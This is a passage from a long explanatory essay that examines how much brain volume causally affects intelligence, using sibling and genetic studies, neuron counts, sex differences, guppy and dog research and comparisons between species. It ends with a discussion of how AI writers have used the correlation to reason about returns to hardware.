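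But the check misses an important case. Suppose a variant makes the developing brain produce more cells, which enlarges the brain and separately improves how it works, both in proportion to the number of extra cells. Variants with larger effects on size would then have larger effects on intelligence, just as they would if size were the cause. This possibility is serious because the 92 genes that Jansen and colleagues linked to both traits are mainly involved in regulating cell growth.

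The estimates in the opposite direction are another reason for caution. Nawaz and colleagues found that variants for education seemed to increase intracranial volume by 0.26 standard deviations per standard deviation of education, a larger effect than any in the table. Years at university can't enlarge a skull that has nearly finished growing, so something other than a direct effect must have produced this result. It may also have inflated the estimates for the effect of brain size.

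An apparent effect of education on brain size may arise because brain size affects education. Some of the genetic variants found in a study of education will then be brain-size variants, and using them to test whether education affects brain size will give a false positive. To avoid this, Xia and colleagues removed variants that were more strongly associated with the outcome than with the supposed cause. After that, variants for higher socioeconomic status (a combination of education, income, occupation and neighbourhood) had no detectable effect on total brain volume. This is consistent with an effect that runs mainly from brain size to socioeconomic status. However, Xia and colleagues warn that choosing variants this way can make the results look more precise than they are.

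### How much of the slope survives

In their 2025 review, Lee and Morris call the link between brain volume and intelligence "probably causal". They use the sibling results to rule out mating patterns as the explanation. They use the uneven overlap between variants to argue against reverse causation and differences in siblings' circumstances. The sibling results deserve more weight than the uneven overlap, which may be largely due to the sizes of the two studies.

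Lee and Morris also doubt that volume itself raises intelligence. Because the agreement between variants weakens as more are included, they suspect that total volume is a proxy for something that usually accompanies it, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions. If so, a variant that adds those neurons would enlarge the brain and raise intelligence, while one that enlarges the skull in some other way would do little for intelligence. The within-family slope would then measure what a person gains from a brain that grew larger in the usual way, including the effects of whatever usually accompanies the extra size.

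For returns in that sense, the sibling comparison gives the most useful estimate. If the standard deviation within each sex is 15 points for IQ and 8 percent for brain volume, a correlation of 0.18 implies 0.18 × 15 / 8, or 0.34 IQ points per 1 percent of volume. The range of plausible correlations, 0.07 to 0.29, gives 0.13 to 0.54 points. Differences in siblings' health or early development could make the middle figure too high, and the genetic estimates are too easily biased by pleiotropy to narrow the range much. A reasonable guess is that about 0.3 of the original 0.5 points per 1 percent is caused by brain size, so a brain 10 percent larger than average would add about 3 IQ points.

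## What brain volume stands in for

If a larger brain raises intelligence, it presumably does so through what the extra volume contains, which might be more neurons, more connections between them, or more white matter to carry signals over long distances. Cortical surface area, which accounts for most of the association between cortical volume and *g*, may matter because a larger surface has room for more neurons. All of these tend to increase with brain volume, but none is perfectly correlated with it. Volume may therefore be only a proxy for whichever of them raises intelligence, as Lee and Morris suspect from the genetic evidence.

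### Counting neurons

According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, of which only 16 billion, or 19 percent, are in the cerebral cortex. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the total against critics of the counting method and the small samples. Most of the neurons outside the cortex are in the cerebellum, so a whole-brain count is a poor guide to the cortex. Researchers interested in intelligence usually count neurons in the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cortex.

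Stereology and the isotropic fractionator, two methods of counting brain cells, both require a dead brain. In stereology, researchers count the cells in small, systematically chosen samples of tissue and scale up the result. With the isotropic fractionator, which is newer, they dissolve the tissue into a liquid, stain the nuclei that belong to neurons and count those in a few drops.

*Neocortical neuron number in humans* (Pakkenberg and Gundersen, 1997) used stereology on 94 Danish brains and found an average of 23 billion neocortical neurons in men and 19 billion in women. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) reports that the individual counts ranged from 14.7 to 32.0 billion. The highest count was more than double the lowest, whereas the largest brain in the MRI sample that Koch cites was about 50 percent larger than the smallest.

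Castro-Fonseca, Morais and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of age and sex on the absolute cell numbers*, used the fractionator on 43 Brazilian brains and found an average of only 10.2 billion neurons, with a standard deviation of 1.7 billion. They left out the inner part of the temporal lobe, but an earlier fractionator count that included it averaged 12.4 billion in four men. The disagreement probably comes mostly from the methods. It matters less here because a method that doubled everyone's count would not change how closely the counts track brain size.

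The Brazilian figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.5 between cortical mass and the number of neurons in the cortex. The number of neurons is cortical mass multiplied by the number of neurons per gram. Mass had a coefficient of variation of 23 percent and neuron density one of 21 percent. If the two were unrelated, the number of neurons would vary by about 31 percent. It varied by only 17 percent, so the heavier cortices must have had fewer neurons per gram.

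The Danish data suggest a closer relationship. In the men's frontal lobes, volume and neuron density each varied by 18 percent. If the two were unrelated, neuron number would vary by about 25 percent and correlate with volume at about 0.7 (0.18/0.25).

Errors affect both estimates. For example, leaving a little white matter attached to the cortex during dissection raises its measured mass and lowers its apparent density. Both estimates also cover only the cortex or part of it, not the whole brain. A correlation of 0.6 between brain volume and neuron number is only a reasonable guess. The relationship could even be weak, as Herculano-Houzel, Messeder and colleagues (2015) found in 19 mice in *When larger brains do not have more neurons*. The mice with more neurons tended to have smaller cells.

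### How a proxy lowers the correlation

Suppose brain volume affects IQ only through some true cause, such as the number of neurons, and correlates with that cause at 0.6. The correlation between volume and IQ is then 0.6 times the correlation between the cause and IQ. If the observed correlation is 0.24, the cause must correlate with IQ at 0.24/0.6, or 0.40. The table repeats this calculation for better and worse proxies.

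| Correlation of volume with the true cause | Implied correlation of the cause with IQ | Variance in IQ explained by the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 7% |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 16% |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 36% |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 64% |

A noisy proxy also flattens the slope. If the true cause has a correlation of 0.40 with IQ, people one standard deviation above the mean on that cause would score 6 points above the mean on average. People one standard deviation above the mean in brain volume would average only 0.6 standard deviations above the mean on the cause, so their average score would be 3.6 points above the mean.

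The return to the true cause depends on how much that cause varies, so it isn't necessarily much higher than the return to volume. If the cause varied by 9 percent, as volume does, the slope would be 0.40 × 15 / 9, or 0.67 IQ points per 1 percent of the cause, compared with 0.40 per 1 percent of volume. But neuron number varied by about 17 percent in the Brazilian sample, which gives a slope of only 0.35 points per 1 percent of neurons. Some of that 17 percent is counting error, so the real slope would be a little steeper. Still, the return to extra neurons need not be large even if volume is a poor proxy for neuron number.

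### Do people with more neurons score higher?

Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* calls it common sense that larger brains raise IQ because they have more neurons, though its author knew of nobody who had checked. The post offers a guess about why more neurons would help. A brain with too few neurons for all the concepts it stores must use each neuron for several of them, and those concepts may interfere with one another.

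In the Danish study *Is There a Correlation Between the Number of Brain Cells and IQ?*, Songthawornpong, Teasdale and colleagues (2020) compared neuron counts from the brains of 50 dead men with their IQ scores from before they became ill. They found no correlation between IQ and the number of cells in the neocortex, and only a weak one between IQ and brain weight.

This is the most direct evidence available on whether neuron number explains the link between brain volume and IQ, and it is evidence against that explanation. If neuron number fully explained the link and correlated with volume at 0.6, it should correlate with IQ at about 0.40. A study of 50 men has about an 83 percent chance of detecting a correlation that large, or somewhat less if the neuron counts contain errors.

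The study could easily have missed a smaller effect. If the true correlation were 0.24, it would have had about a 39 percent chance of detecting it. Counting across the whole neocortex would also make an effect confined to certain regions harder to detect, and Lee and Morris raise the possibility of such an effect. A 90 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24 would require about 180 brains, and nobody has published counts for that many brains alongside test scores.

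The best available evidence on other kinds of cell comes from the same study, in which Songthawornpong and colleagues also counted glial cells and measured important areas of grey and white matter. The correlations with IQ were again close to zero and not statistically significant. These results have the same limits as the one for neurons because the study included only 50 brains.

### Brains of the same size can differ

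Whatever raises intelligence may also vary among people whose brains are the same size. If brain volume and neuron number correlate at 0.6, the Brazilian figures imply that neuron number has a standard deviation of about 1.4 billion among people with identical brain volumes, which is 80 percent of the standard deviation in the whole sample.

Brain size can also decline with age without a matching loss of neurons. In the Brazilian brains, total mass was lower in older people (a correlation of −0.31 with age), but the number of cortical neurons was nearly unrelated to age (−0.08). The frontal lobes of older people had about 25 percent fewer non-neuronal cells, yet everyone in the sample had been cognitively healthy. Pakkenberg and Gundersen found about 10 percent fewer neurons in the oldest Danes than in the youngest, but unlike Castro-Fonseca and colleagues, they could not examine the tissue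 for early dementia.

Brains of the same size can differ even more in their connections. *Aging and the human neocortex* estimates that the neocortex has about 150 trillion synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. That is roughly 7,500 per neuron if the neocortex has 20 billion neurons and 15,000 if it has 10 billion. Their strength or arrangement can change without noticeably changing the brain's volume. *Human Intelligence* cites evidence that people with better connections between certain regions, such as the prefrontal and parietal cortices, tend to be more intelligent.

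Signal speed may also matter. Dicke and Roth (2016) find in *Neuronal factors determining high intelligence* that the number of cortical neurons, combined with their packing density and conduction speed, best predicts intelligence across mammals.

A brain could therefore improve a great deal without growing, just as extra volume without more of the true cause would add nothing.

### A test: men and women

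If the slope applied to any difference in brain size, it would predict a gap in average IQ between men and women. The table shows the predicted gaps, which are the slopes from the earlier sections multiplied by the 10.6 percent difference in mean brain volume that Ritchie and colleagues found in UK Biobank.

| Slope | IQ points per 1% of volume | Predicted gap in IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Whole association with *g* | 0.5 | 5.3 |
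| Best guess for the causal part | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| Low end for the causal part | 0.13 | 1.4 |

In the Dunedin study, men and women both have a mean IQ of about 100. With 857 people, chance would typically change the difference between the sexes by only about 1 point, so a 5-point gap should be obvious and a 3-point gap would probably be visible.

Goriely's slope for that study is 2.5 IQ points per 100 cubic centimetres. Men's brains are on average 140 cubic centimetres larger than women's, so the slope predicts a gap of 3.5 points. This is probably too low, because he fitted one line to both sexes. If men and women have the same average IQ despite the difference in brain volume, combining them flattens the line. Within each sex, the slope would be nearly 4 points per 100 cubic centimetres, and the predicted gap would be more than 5 points.

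The results from UK Biobank are less clear. Men scored 2.7 points higher than women on the short reasoning test, a smaller gap than a slope of 0.4 predicts. But Nave and colleagues found shallower slopes for this test, which predict a gap of only 2 to 3 points, consistent with the observed one. The prediction does fail on the broader IQ test used in Dunedin, which is the better measure of general ability.

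### Why the prediction fails

Research that Castro-Fonseca and colleagues cite found that men's brains remain larger than women's after a correction for height. Pakkenberg and Gundersen also found that body size had no influence on neuron number once they had taken sex and age into account. These findings weaken one possible explanation, that some of men's extra brain volume serves their larger bodies and does nothing for thinking.

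Nave and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the idea that the extra brain volume of taller people is useless for thinking. If it were, holding height constant would remove irrelevant variation and strengthen the relationship between volume and test scores, but the coefficient fell slightly, from 0.21 to 0.19. This is not decisive, because good childhood nutrition could make people both taller and better at tests, and holding height constant would then lower the coefficient.

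Nave and colleagues suggest that women's thicker cortex may compensate for their smaller brains, but the known effect of thickness seems too weak. In the three British cohorts, a difference of one standard deviation in average thickness went with a difference of only 0.07 standard deviations in *g*, or about 1 IQ point. To offset 3 to 5 IQ points, women's cortices would have to be at least three standard deviations thicker than men's, and the two sexes would hardly overlap in thickness.

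Denser packing of neurons in women's brains would be a better explanation if neuron counts were consistent. In the Brazilian sample, men's brains were 15 percent heavier but had only 3 percent more cortical neurons (10.3 billion compared with 10.0 billion). At 0.35 IQ points for each 1 percent more neurons, the predicted IQ gap between men and women shrinks to about 1 point.

Danish counts, however, found more neurons in men than in women. The difference is 21 percent in Pakkenberg and Gundersen's averages and 19 percent in *Neocortical glial cell numbers in human brains* (2008), a smaller count of 31 brains. Walløe and colleagues add that neuron density does not differ between the sexes and that men and women with brains of equal size have equal numbers of neurons. On these figures, the same slope predicts a gap of about 7 points, so neuron number is worse than volume at explaining why the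 sexes score alike.

The two sets of counts may conflict less than they seem, because the Brazilian sample included only 11 women and its results are compatible with men having up to about 15 percent more neurons. A larger sample might therefore rule out the packing explanation.

The way psychologists build IQ tests could also explain why men and women have similar average scores. Men do better on average at tasks such as rotating shapes in the mind, and women at tasks such as producing words quickly, according to research that Castro-Fonseca and colleagues review. If men led by 4 points on spatial tests and women by 4 points on verbal ones, an average that weighted both equally would show no gap, but one that gave spatial tests three quarters of the weight would put men 2 points ahead. Test makers who drop questions that favour one sex, or balance them with questions that favour the other,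 will tend to produce equal averages whatever the sexes' brains are like.

To the extent that they do this, equal IQs are weak evidence that something in women's brains compensates for their smaller size. But balancing is only a partial explanation. If a larger brain raised general ability, it should help with verbal tests as well as spatial ones, so men's lower scores on some verbal tests still need another cause. None of the four explanations has strong support, and several may each contribute a little.

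Even if differences in brain structure do offset size, as Pietschnig argues, size could still raise scores among men and among women considered separately.

### From individuals to groups

The failed prediction illustrates a general problem with applying a slope among individuals to differences between groups. For the members of one group, the line of best fit is

IQ = *a* + *b* × volume.

*b* is the slope, and *a* sets the height of the line. Another group can have the same slope but a different *a*, because *a* reflects everything else that affects the group's average, such as schooling, health, the organisation of the brain and the choice of test questions. The gap between the two groups' averages is therefore *b* times the difference in mean volume, plus the difference in *a*.

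For men and women, the first part is about 5 points if the slope is 0.5 points per 1 percent. If their average IQs are equal, the second part must be about 5 points in the opposite direction. A study of only men or only women, however large, could not have revealed this.

The same reasoning applies to nations and ethnic groups. A difference in average brain volume, even if measured perfectly, would not show that two groups differ in average ability or which would score higher. Evidence that brain size affects ability within each group would not change this, because *a* could still differ between the groups for unrelated reasons. The nineteenth-century writers who ranked groups by skull size would have been wrong to do so even if they had measured the skulls correctly and known the modern correlation.

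### Larger brains in later generations

Comparing generations is another way to test the slope. Peters (1998) describes work by Haug, who estimated that average height had been rising by about 1 millimetre a year and argued that brain weight had risen too. Over 40 years, height would rise by 4 centimetres, or about 2.4 percent of a height of 170 centimetres. If brains had also grown by 2.4 percent in every dimension, their volume would have risen by about 7 percent. This is a high estimate, because taller people's brains are not usually larger in full proportion to their bodies.

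A 7 percent increase in volume would predict a rise of about 3.6 IQ points with a slope of 0.5, or 2.2 points with the causal slope of 0.3. Average IQ scores rose by roughly 3 points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. That is about 12 points in 40 years, so growth in brain size could explain at most about a third of the rise, and probably much less.

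It is also unclear whether the later generations gained any neurons. Peters contrasts Haug's argument with Pakkenberg and Gundersen's finding that body size does not affect neuron number. He also points out that researchers can look for neuron loss with age only by comparing old people with younger ones who grew up with better food and health care. Some of the 10 percent difference between the oldest and youngest Danes could therefore be due to differences between generations rather than aging.

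The slope of IQ on brain volume predicts a gap between men and women that does not appear on broad IQ tests, and it predicts only a small part of the change in scores between generations. Schooling, health and familiarity with tests all changed during the twentieth century, and any of them could have raised scores without enlarging brains.

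## Whether the slope continues outside the normal human range

If the causal slope of about 0.3 IQ points per 1 percent of volume continued unchanged, doubling the brain would add 20 to 30 points. Discussions of whether the slope would continue often merge two questions. One is how much ability extra size adds if the brain's organisation stays the same. The other is how much it adds if evolution or an engineer also reorganises the brain to suit its new size, perhaps by dividing the cortex into more specialised areas or changing which regions communicate directly. Doubling the brain could add little ability without reorganisation and a lot with it.

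Healthy people's brains come close to sharing a fixed design because they develop according to much the same plan. Different species have had millions of years to adapt their brains to their size. The table shows the range of sizes that the main comparisons cover, and also gives it in doublings, so a brain 1.41 times as large as another is half a doubling larger.

| Comparison | Largest brain relative to smallest | Doublings | Design |
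|---|---|---|---|
| Guppies bred for large and small brains | 1.15 times | 0.2 | Nearly fixed |
| The middle 95 percent of human adults | 1.44 times | 0.5 | Nearly fixed |
| Dog breeds | 2.2 times | 1.1 | Partly adapted |
| Great tits and chimpanzees | 1,000 times | 10 | Adapted |

The comparisons between brains of nearly the same design cover less than one doubling of brain size, and the one that covers many doublings is between species that differ in much more than size.

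### Looking for a bend in the human data

The meta-analyses can't show whether the slope changes as brains get larger, because they pool correlations, and a correlation only measures how well a straight line fits. Researchers can look for a change in slope in a cohort study, where they have every person's brain volume and score. Nave and colleagues saw signs of flattening at both ends of the range, but in too few people to be strong evidence.

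A simple way to test for a bend is to fit the curve

IQ = 100 + *bx* + *cx*²,

where *x* is the percentage by which a brain exceeds the average. If *c* is negative, returns are falling. With 13,608 people, as in Nave and colleagues' study, and a good IQ test, the margin of error on *c* would be about 0.002. For a brain 18 percent larger than average, *x*² is 324, so this uncertainty changes the predicted IQ by less than 1 point. For a brain of twice the average size, *x*² is 10,000, and the same uncertainty is about 21 points in either direction. Even that assumes the curve keeps the same form far beyond the last person in the sample.

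### Very small and very large human brains

Brains far outside the healthy size range are usually the result of a disorder. Doctors usually diagnose microcephaly when a child's head circumference is at least two standard deviations below average for the child's age and sex. A Zika infection during pregnancy can cause it by killing the cells that would have produced neurons. Mutations in *ASPM*, a gene that helps these cells divide, can also cause it, and may leave an adult with a brain less than half the usual size. People with severe microcephaly usually have an intellectual disability.

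The slope also predicts low scores for people with very small brains. At 0.5 points per 1 percent of volume, someone with a half-sized brain would have an IQ of 75 on the straight line and 65 on the logarithmic curve. But an infection that destroys some of the brain can also damage the rest, and a shortage of neurons early in development changes how the cortex folds and connects. The *ASPM* cases come closest to a change in size alone, though even in those cases we can't separate the effect of having fewer neurons from the effect of abnormal connections.

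Megalencephaly, which Pietschnig cites as evidence against the importance of size, has the same problem. Many cases come from mutations that make cells grow too much, which can produce oversized neurons, cells in the wrong places and epilepsy. Large-headed people without symptoms are also less likely to see a specialist. If the correlation is 0.24, healthy people whose brains are more than two standard deviations larger than average should score 8 or 9 points above the mean. Patients with megalencephaly tend to score below it, probably because the disorder damages the brain.

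The brains of famous people are no better as evidence. The French anatomist Paul Broca claimed that skilled workers and prominent people had larger brains than others, according to *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures*. But the novelist Ivan Turgenev's brain weighed about 2,000 grams, while that of Anatole France, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature, weighed only about 1,000.

Both kinds of case should occur when the correlation is weak. With a correlation of 0.24, in a city of a million adults, about 1,600 people with an IQ above 130 would have a brain more than two standard deviations larger than average, and about 100 would have one more than two standard deviations smaller than average.

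### Breeding guppies for larger brains

A breeding experiment can change brain size without a disorder. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy* (2013), Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues bred guppies for large or small brains relative to their bodies. They started with three separate populations of 75 pairs (*Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*). Because they could weigh a brain only after killing the fish, they let each pair breed first, then continued the large-brained and small-brained lines with offspring from the top and bottom 20 percent of pairs. After two generations, the lines differed in relative brain size by 9 percent (*Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*).

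To test learning, the researchers put a card with two symbols on one side of a tank and a card with four on the other, and always placed food beside the same number. They then removed the food and recorded which side each fish swam to first. Large-brained females chose the correct number more often. The extra brain tissue also had drawbacks. Large-brained females had smaller guts, and large-brained fish produced fewer offspring.

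Two other biologists, Healy and Rowe, objected that the small-brained fish might have eaten less during training, or that the large-brained fish might have preferred four symbols from the start. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, replied that the fish had no other food and all ate every day, and that preferences in untrained fish from the same lines did not differ significantly with brain size. These are good answers, but Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, later found that the lines also differed in personality. The large-brained fish were more proactive, which might help them do better in a test without being better at learning.

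The relative sizes of different brain regions did not differ between the lines, so this is the nearest thing to an experiment that varies brain size while keeping the brain's design fixed. It still doesn't isolate size completely. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1* traces the difference in brain size to the activity of a single gene, best known for its role in blood vessel growth. If the gene also improved the brain's blood supply, it might help learning independently of brain size. The human genetic studies have the same problem of pleiotropy.

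Later tests gave mixed results. *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) found that large-brained males learned their way through a maze to a female faster. But when the researchers exposed the fish to predators, brain size affected survival only in females.

Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020) reported the most demanding test in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal*. By the fifth generation, the lines differed by 15.4 percent in relative brain size and 11.9 percent in number of neurons. The researchers trained 96 females from a later generation to find food under either a red or a yellow disc. Both groups learned this equally well. The researchers then switched the rewarded colour ten times, with 30 trials after each switch.

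After a rule switch, large-brained fish made more errors on the first trial but improved faster. Boussard and colleagues interpret the first-trial errors as a sign of better memory of the previous rule. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since a fish that was merely slow to give up a habit would make the same errors.

An animal that understands the task should handle each switch better than the last, but both groups got worse over the ten switches. On the last day, the large-brained fish were right 68 percent of the time and the small-brained fish 63 percent, when guessing would give 50. Boussard and colleagues conclude that the difference in brain size was too small to produce the better strategies that some species have. But neither group mastered the test, so it couldn't show much difference in strategy.

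The guppies are better evidence than any human study that breeding for a larger brain can improve learning. But they don't provide a slope for people, and a 15 percent difference can't show what a doubling would do. Leslie Aiello, an anthropologist who studies the costs of large brains, told National Geographic in *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was wary of extending the conclusion beyond guppies and wanted similar experiments on mammals.

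### Dog breeds

Dogs vary in size far more than people do. In 2019, Daniel Horschler and colleagues compared 74 breeds using tests that owners had given their dogs through the citizen-science project Dognition. The breeds' estimated average brain weights ranged from 55 to 122 grams, a little more than twofold. Breeds with larger brains had better short-term memory and self-control. Horschler and MacLean (2019) report correlations of about 0.54 for these main findings in *Leveraging brain–body scaling relationships for comparative studies*.

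The correlation in dogs is much higher than the one in humans, but the two aren't comparable. The dog figure is calculated from breed averages, and averaging removes most of the differences between individual dogs. This would make it higher than the correlation among individuals even if brain size mattered no more in dogs than in people.

The researchers also had no brain measurements for these dogs, so they calculated each breed's brain weight from its average body weight, using a formula from an older study. Montgomery criticised this method in *Are brain weights estimated from scaling relationships suitable for comparative studies*. The older study's estimates differed from the actual brain weights by 5.3 percent on average and by up to 13.9 percent. More seriously, a brain weight calculated from body weight adds no information beyond the body weight itself.

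Horschler and MacLean answer the first criticism well. An error of 5 percent matters little when brains vary by more than a factor of two, though it would matter a lot among brains of nearly equal size. They illustrate this with data on 1,552 mammal species. When they took samples of equal size from narrower and narrower ranges of brain weight, the correlation between brain and body weight fell each time. The narrow range of human brain sizes weakens the correlation with IQ in the same way.

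They concede the second criticism, that their data could not separate the effects of brain size from those of body size. They think the brain is the more plausible cause because cognition depends on it. That is reasonable, but large and small dogs may also differ in how their owners treat them and in what breeders selected them for.

Brain size didn't predict dogs' social intelligence, measured by how well they followed a human's pointing. In the University of Arizona's *Do Bigger Brains Equal Smarter Dogs?*, Horschler calls size "probably a proxy for something else", such as the number of neurons or their connections. *Breed differences in social cognition, inhibitory control, and spatial problem-solving ability* found no significant differences between breeds in the short-term memory of 822 dogs. Border Collies and Australian Shepherds, both medium-sized, were among the best at a test of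 self-control. Herding dogs have to restrain their urge to attack, so selection for herding may explain their scores better than brain size does.

### Comparing species

The largest comparison between species, by Evan MacLean and colleagues in 2014, tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In one, as *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes it, the animals had to stop searching for food in its usual place after seeing someone move it. In the other, they had to get food out of a transparent tube by reaching round to the open end instead of straight at the food. Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain volume was the best predictor of performance.

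Later studies of the tube test weaken this result. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* found that these birds did about as well as great apes, although absolute brain size did predict performance among the birds, as Chappell (2016) notes in *Bird brains*. Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018), in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, found that great tits passed 80 percent of the time, almost as often as crows and apes. A great tit has 0.1 percent of a chimpanzee's brain volume, so ten doublings of the brain seem to add very little on this test. Guppies, whose brains are less than a hundredth the size of the smallest in MacLean and colleagues' study, also perform like mammals and birds in such tests, according to *Fish perform like mammals and birds in inhibitory motor control tasks*.

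These results may show mainly that the test is too easy. Holding back one movement is among the least demanding forms of self-control, and a great tit that can do it still can't do most of what a chimpanzee can. Brain size predicts performance better on broader measures. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* cites a comparison of 39 carnivore species in which brain size relative to body size predicted success at solving a problem, but it also calls the general hypothesis "highly controversial". *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* found no relation between brain size and performance on a social task across a small number of lemur species.

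Across species, the number of neurons in the cortex seems to predict intelligence better than brain volume does. A cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, but the cow isn't noticeably smarter, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. An elephant's brain weighs about 5 kilograms, more than three times as much as a human's. But 97 percent of its neurons are in the cerebellum, and its cortex has only about 5 billion, compared with 15 billion in humans, according to *Neurons And Intelligence*. Crows and parrots have small brains packed with tiny neurons, which may explain how they match much larger animals in intelligence.

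*Neurons And Intelligence* also describes a survey in which people judged birds to be about as smart as primates with similar numbers of neurons. That fits the theory, but people's impressions are a weak measure of animal intelligence. Animals that resemble us or have learned to live among us may seem smarter than they are.

The number of neurons increases with brain volume at different rates in different groups of mammals. An owl monkey has about twice the brain mass of a marmoset and about twice as many neurons. In rodents, doubling brain mass adds only about 60 percent more neurons, because the neurons also get larger. A rodent would need a 45-kilogram brain to have as many neurons as a human. The return to doubling brain size therefore depends partly on whether the neurons stay the same size.

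### Steep between species, shallow within them

Species can differ greatly in ability even if brain size has only a small effect within each one. Suppose three related species have the averages in this table, and that an animal whose brain is 10 percent larger than its species' average scores 2 points higher.

| Species | Average brain volume (cubic cm) | Average score | Score with a brain 10% larger |
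|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 22 |
| B | 200 | 60 | 62 |
| C | 400 | 100 | 102 |

Between species, each doubling of brain volume is associated with 40 extra points. Within a species, a 10 percent increase in volume is associated with 2 extra points, or about 15 per doubling if scores rise with the logarithm of volume. The other 25 points come from other differences between the species, such as how their brains are wired or how long their young spend learning. In the equation for comparing groups, these 25 points are the difference in *a*. The difference in *a* seems to cancel the effect of size between men and women, but it adds to that effect between these species.

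Natural selection makes such an addition likely. Large brains take resources from other organs and from reproduction, as the guppies' smaller guts and fewer offspring suggest, so a species will usually keep one only if its way of life makes greater ability useful. Selection will then favour any change in organisation that makes better use of the extra tissue. The relation between species therefore mostly reflects the returns to larger brains whose organisation has also adapted, and applying it to a human brain that only grew would overstate the gain.

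But the slope within a species may also be too shallow, because volume is only a proxy for things like the number of neurons. Suppose that 1 percent more neurons adds 0.5 points, and that a person with 10 percent more brain volume has only 6 percent more neurons on average. The slope among people is then 0.3 points per 1 percent of volume. Across primate species, doubling the brain roughly doubles the number of neurons, so the slope would be about 0.5. Some of the difference between the steep and shallow slopes could therefore be a real effect of size that is understated in human data. The same uncertainty affects the comparison between humans and chimpanzees that forecasters often use.

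### Why returns might fall

Larger brains are harder to wire. If every neuron is to stay connected to the same share of the others, doubling the number of neurons quadruples the number of connections. A brain with twice the volume is also about 26 percent longer, wider and taller, so signals have further to go. Thicker axons, the fibres that carry the signals, are faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up signals by only about 40 percent, according to Scientific American. An axon that is 26 percent longer would have to be about 60 percent wider to carry signals from end to end in the same time, and its volume would more than triple.

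In mammals with larger brains, each neuron connects to a smaller share of the other neurons, and white matter takes up more of the brain. Their axons are thicker, but not thick enough to prevent longer delays. Wiring seems to matter for intelligence in people too. In a 2014 study by Emiliano Santarnecchi, people whose brain areas communicated through fewer intermediate areas tended to have higher IQs.

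Reorganising the brain can reduce these drawbacks. Large mammals group neurons with similar functions into modules, with many connections within each module and few long ones between modules. Mark Changizi, a theoretical neurobiologist, thinks this specialisation only keeps a large brain working and is no sign that it is smarter. Primates have a better solution, since most of their neurons stay small even in species with larger brains. Chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans have 20 to 40 billion neurons in the whole brain and humans have about 86 billion, so our ancestors' neuron count at least doubled without longer wiring cancelling the benefit.

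Neurons may not be able to get much smaller. In axons narrower than about 150 to 200 nanometres, random openings of pores in the membrane set off false signals. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, calculates that axons in the human cortex are already close to this limit.

These arguments are a good reason to expect diminishing returns from doubling the size of a human brain without reorganising it to handle the extra connections. They don't establish how fast returns would fall, and they give no reason to expect a sharp limit just above the human range. Returns could hold up for longer if the brain's design were adapted to its larger size.

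The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy at rest, and a brain twice the size would use about a third if each gram of tissue still needed the same amount. Our ancestors might not have found enough extra food to support this, so evolution could have stopped enlarging the brain while further growth would still have brought large gains in ability.

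## How the correlation has been used in arguments about machine intelligence

Computers don't face the need for food or the dangers of childbirth that may have limited the size of human brains, so some writers on artificial intelligence have used the correlation to guess what extra hardware might do for a machine. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon did so in a 2012 paper on the intelligence explosion, the idea that machines able to design better machines would soon far surpass human intelligence. In the version discussed in *Draft of Muehlhauser and Salamon intelligence explosion*, they cite McDaniel's meta-analysis for a correlation of about 0.35 and mention it alongside the larger size of the human brain as a rough hint that more hardware helps.

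The correlation is some evidence that larger brains increase intelligence, but it doesn't show by how much. It would be positive whether a brain ten times the normal size added 10 IQ points or 300.

### Yudkowsky on von Neumann and large heads

In 2013, Yudkowsky asked how much an AI could gain by using its intelligence to improve itself, either by acquiring hardware or by writing better algorithms. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average and dies out if it leads to fewer than one. Self-improvement might likewise grow or die out, depending partly on the returns to size.

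He puts the correlation between brain size and IQ at about 0.3 but thinks it is too confounded to use for estimating the returns to brain size. He draws two modest conclusions from the differences between people.

One of Yudkowsky's arguments concerns the mathematician John von Neumann, who had a reputation among other great scientists as the cleverest of them. His scientific output was far more than twice that of an average person, but his brain apparently wasn't even twice the average size, since people would have mentioned a head that large. Yudkowsky thinks it much likelier that other factors can raise scientific productivity greatly without much extra brain size than that a slightly larger brain brings enormous gains. His view fits the modest share of variance in intelligence that brain volume explains, but it doesn't show what von Neumann would have gained from a larger brain.

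The other conclusion is that a brain 25 percent larger than average can't be enough for superintelligence, because some people already have brains that large. If brain volume has a standard deviation of 9 percent, about one adult in 370 does. At 0.4 IQ points per 1 percent of brain volume, these people should score about 10 points above average. This rules out a sudden leap in ability just above the average size, at least for a brain of the human design, but not a leap at three times the average size.

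### Two returns in one brain size

Evolution seems a more promising source of evidence, since it enlarged the brains of our ancestors over millions of years. But natural selection favours a larger brain only if the extra tissue improves thinking and the better thinking leads to more surviving offspring. Yudkowsky calls these the cognitive return on brain size and the fitness return on cognition. Selection responds to their product:

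gain in offspring per 1% of brain = ability gained per 1% of brain × gain in offspring per unit of ability.

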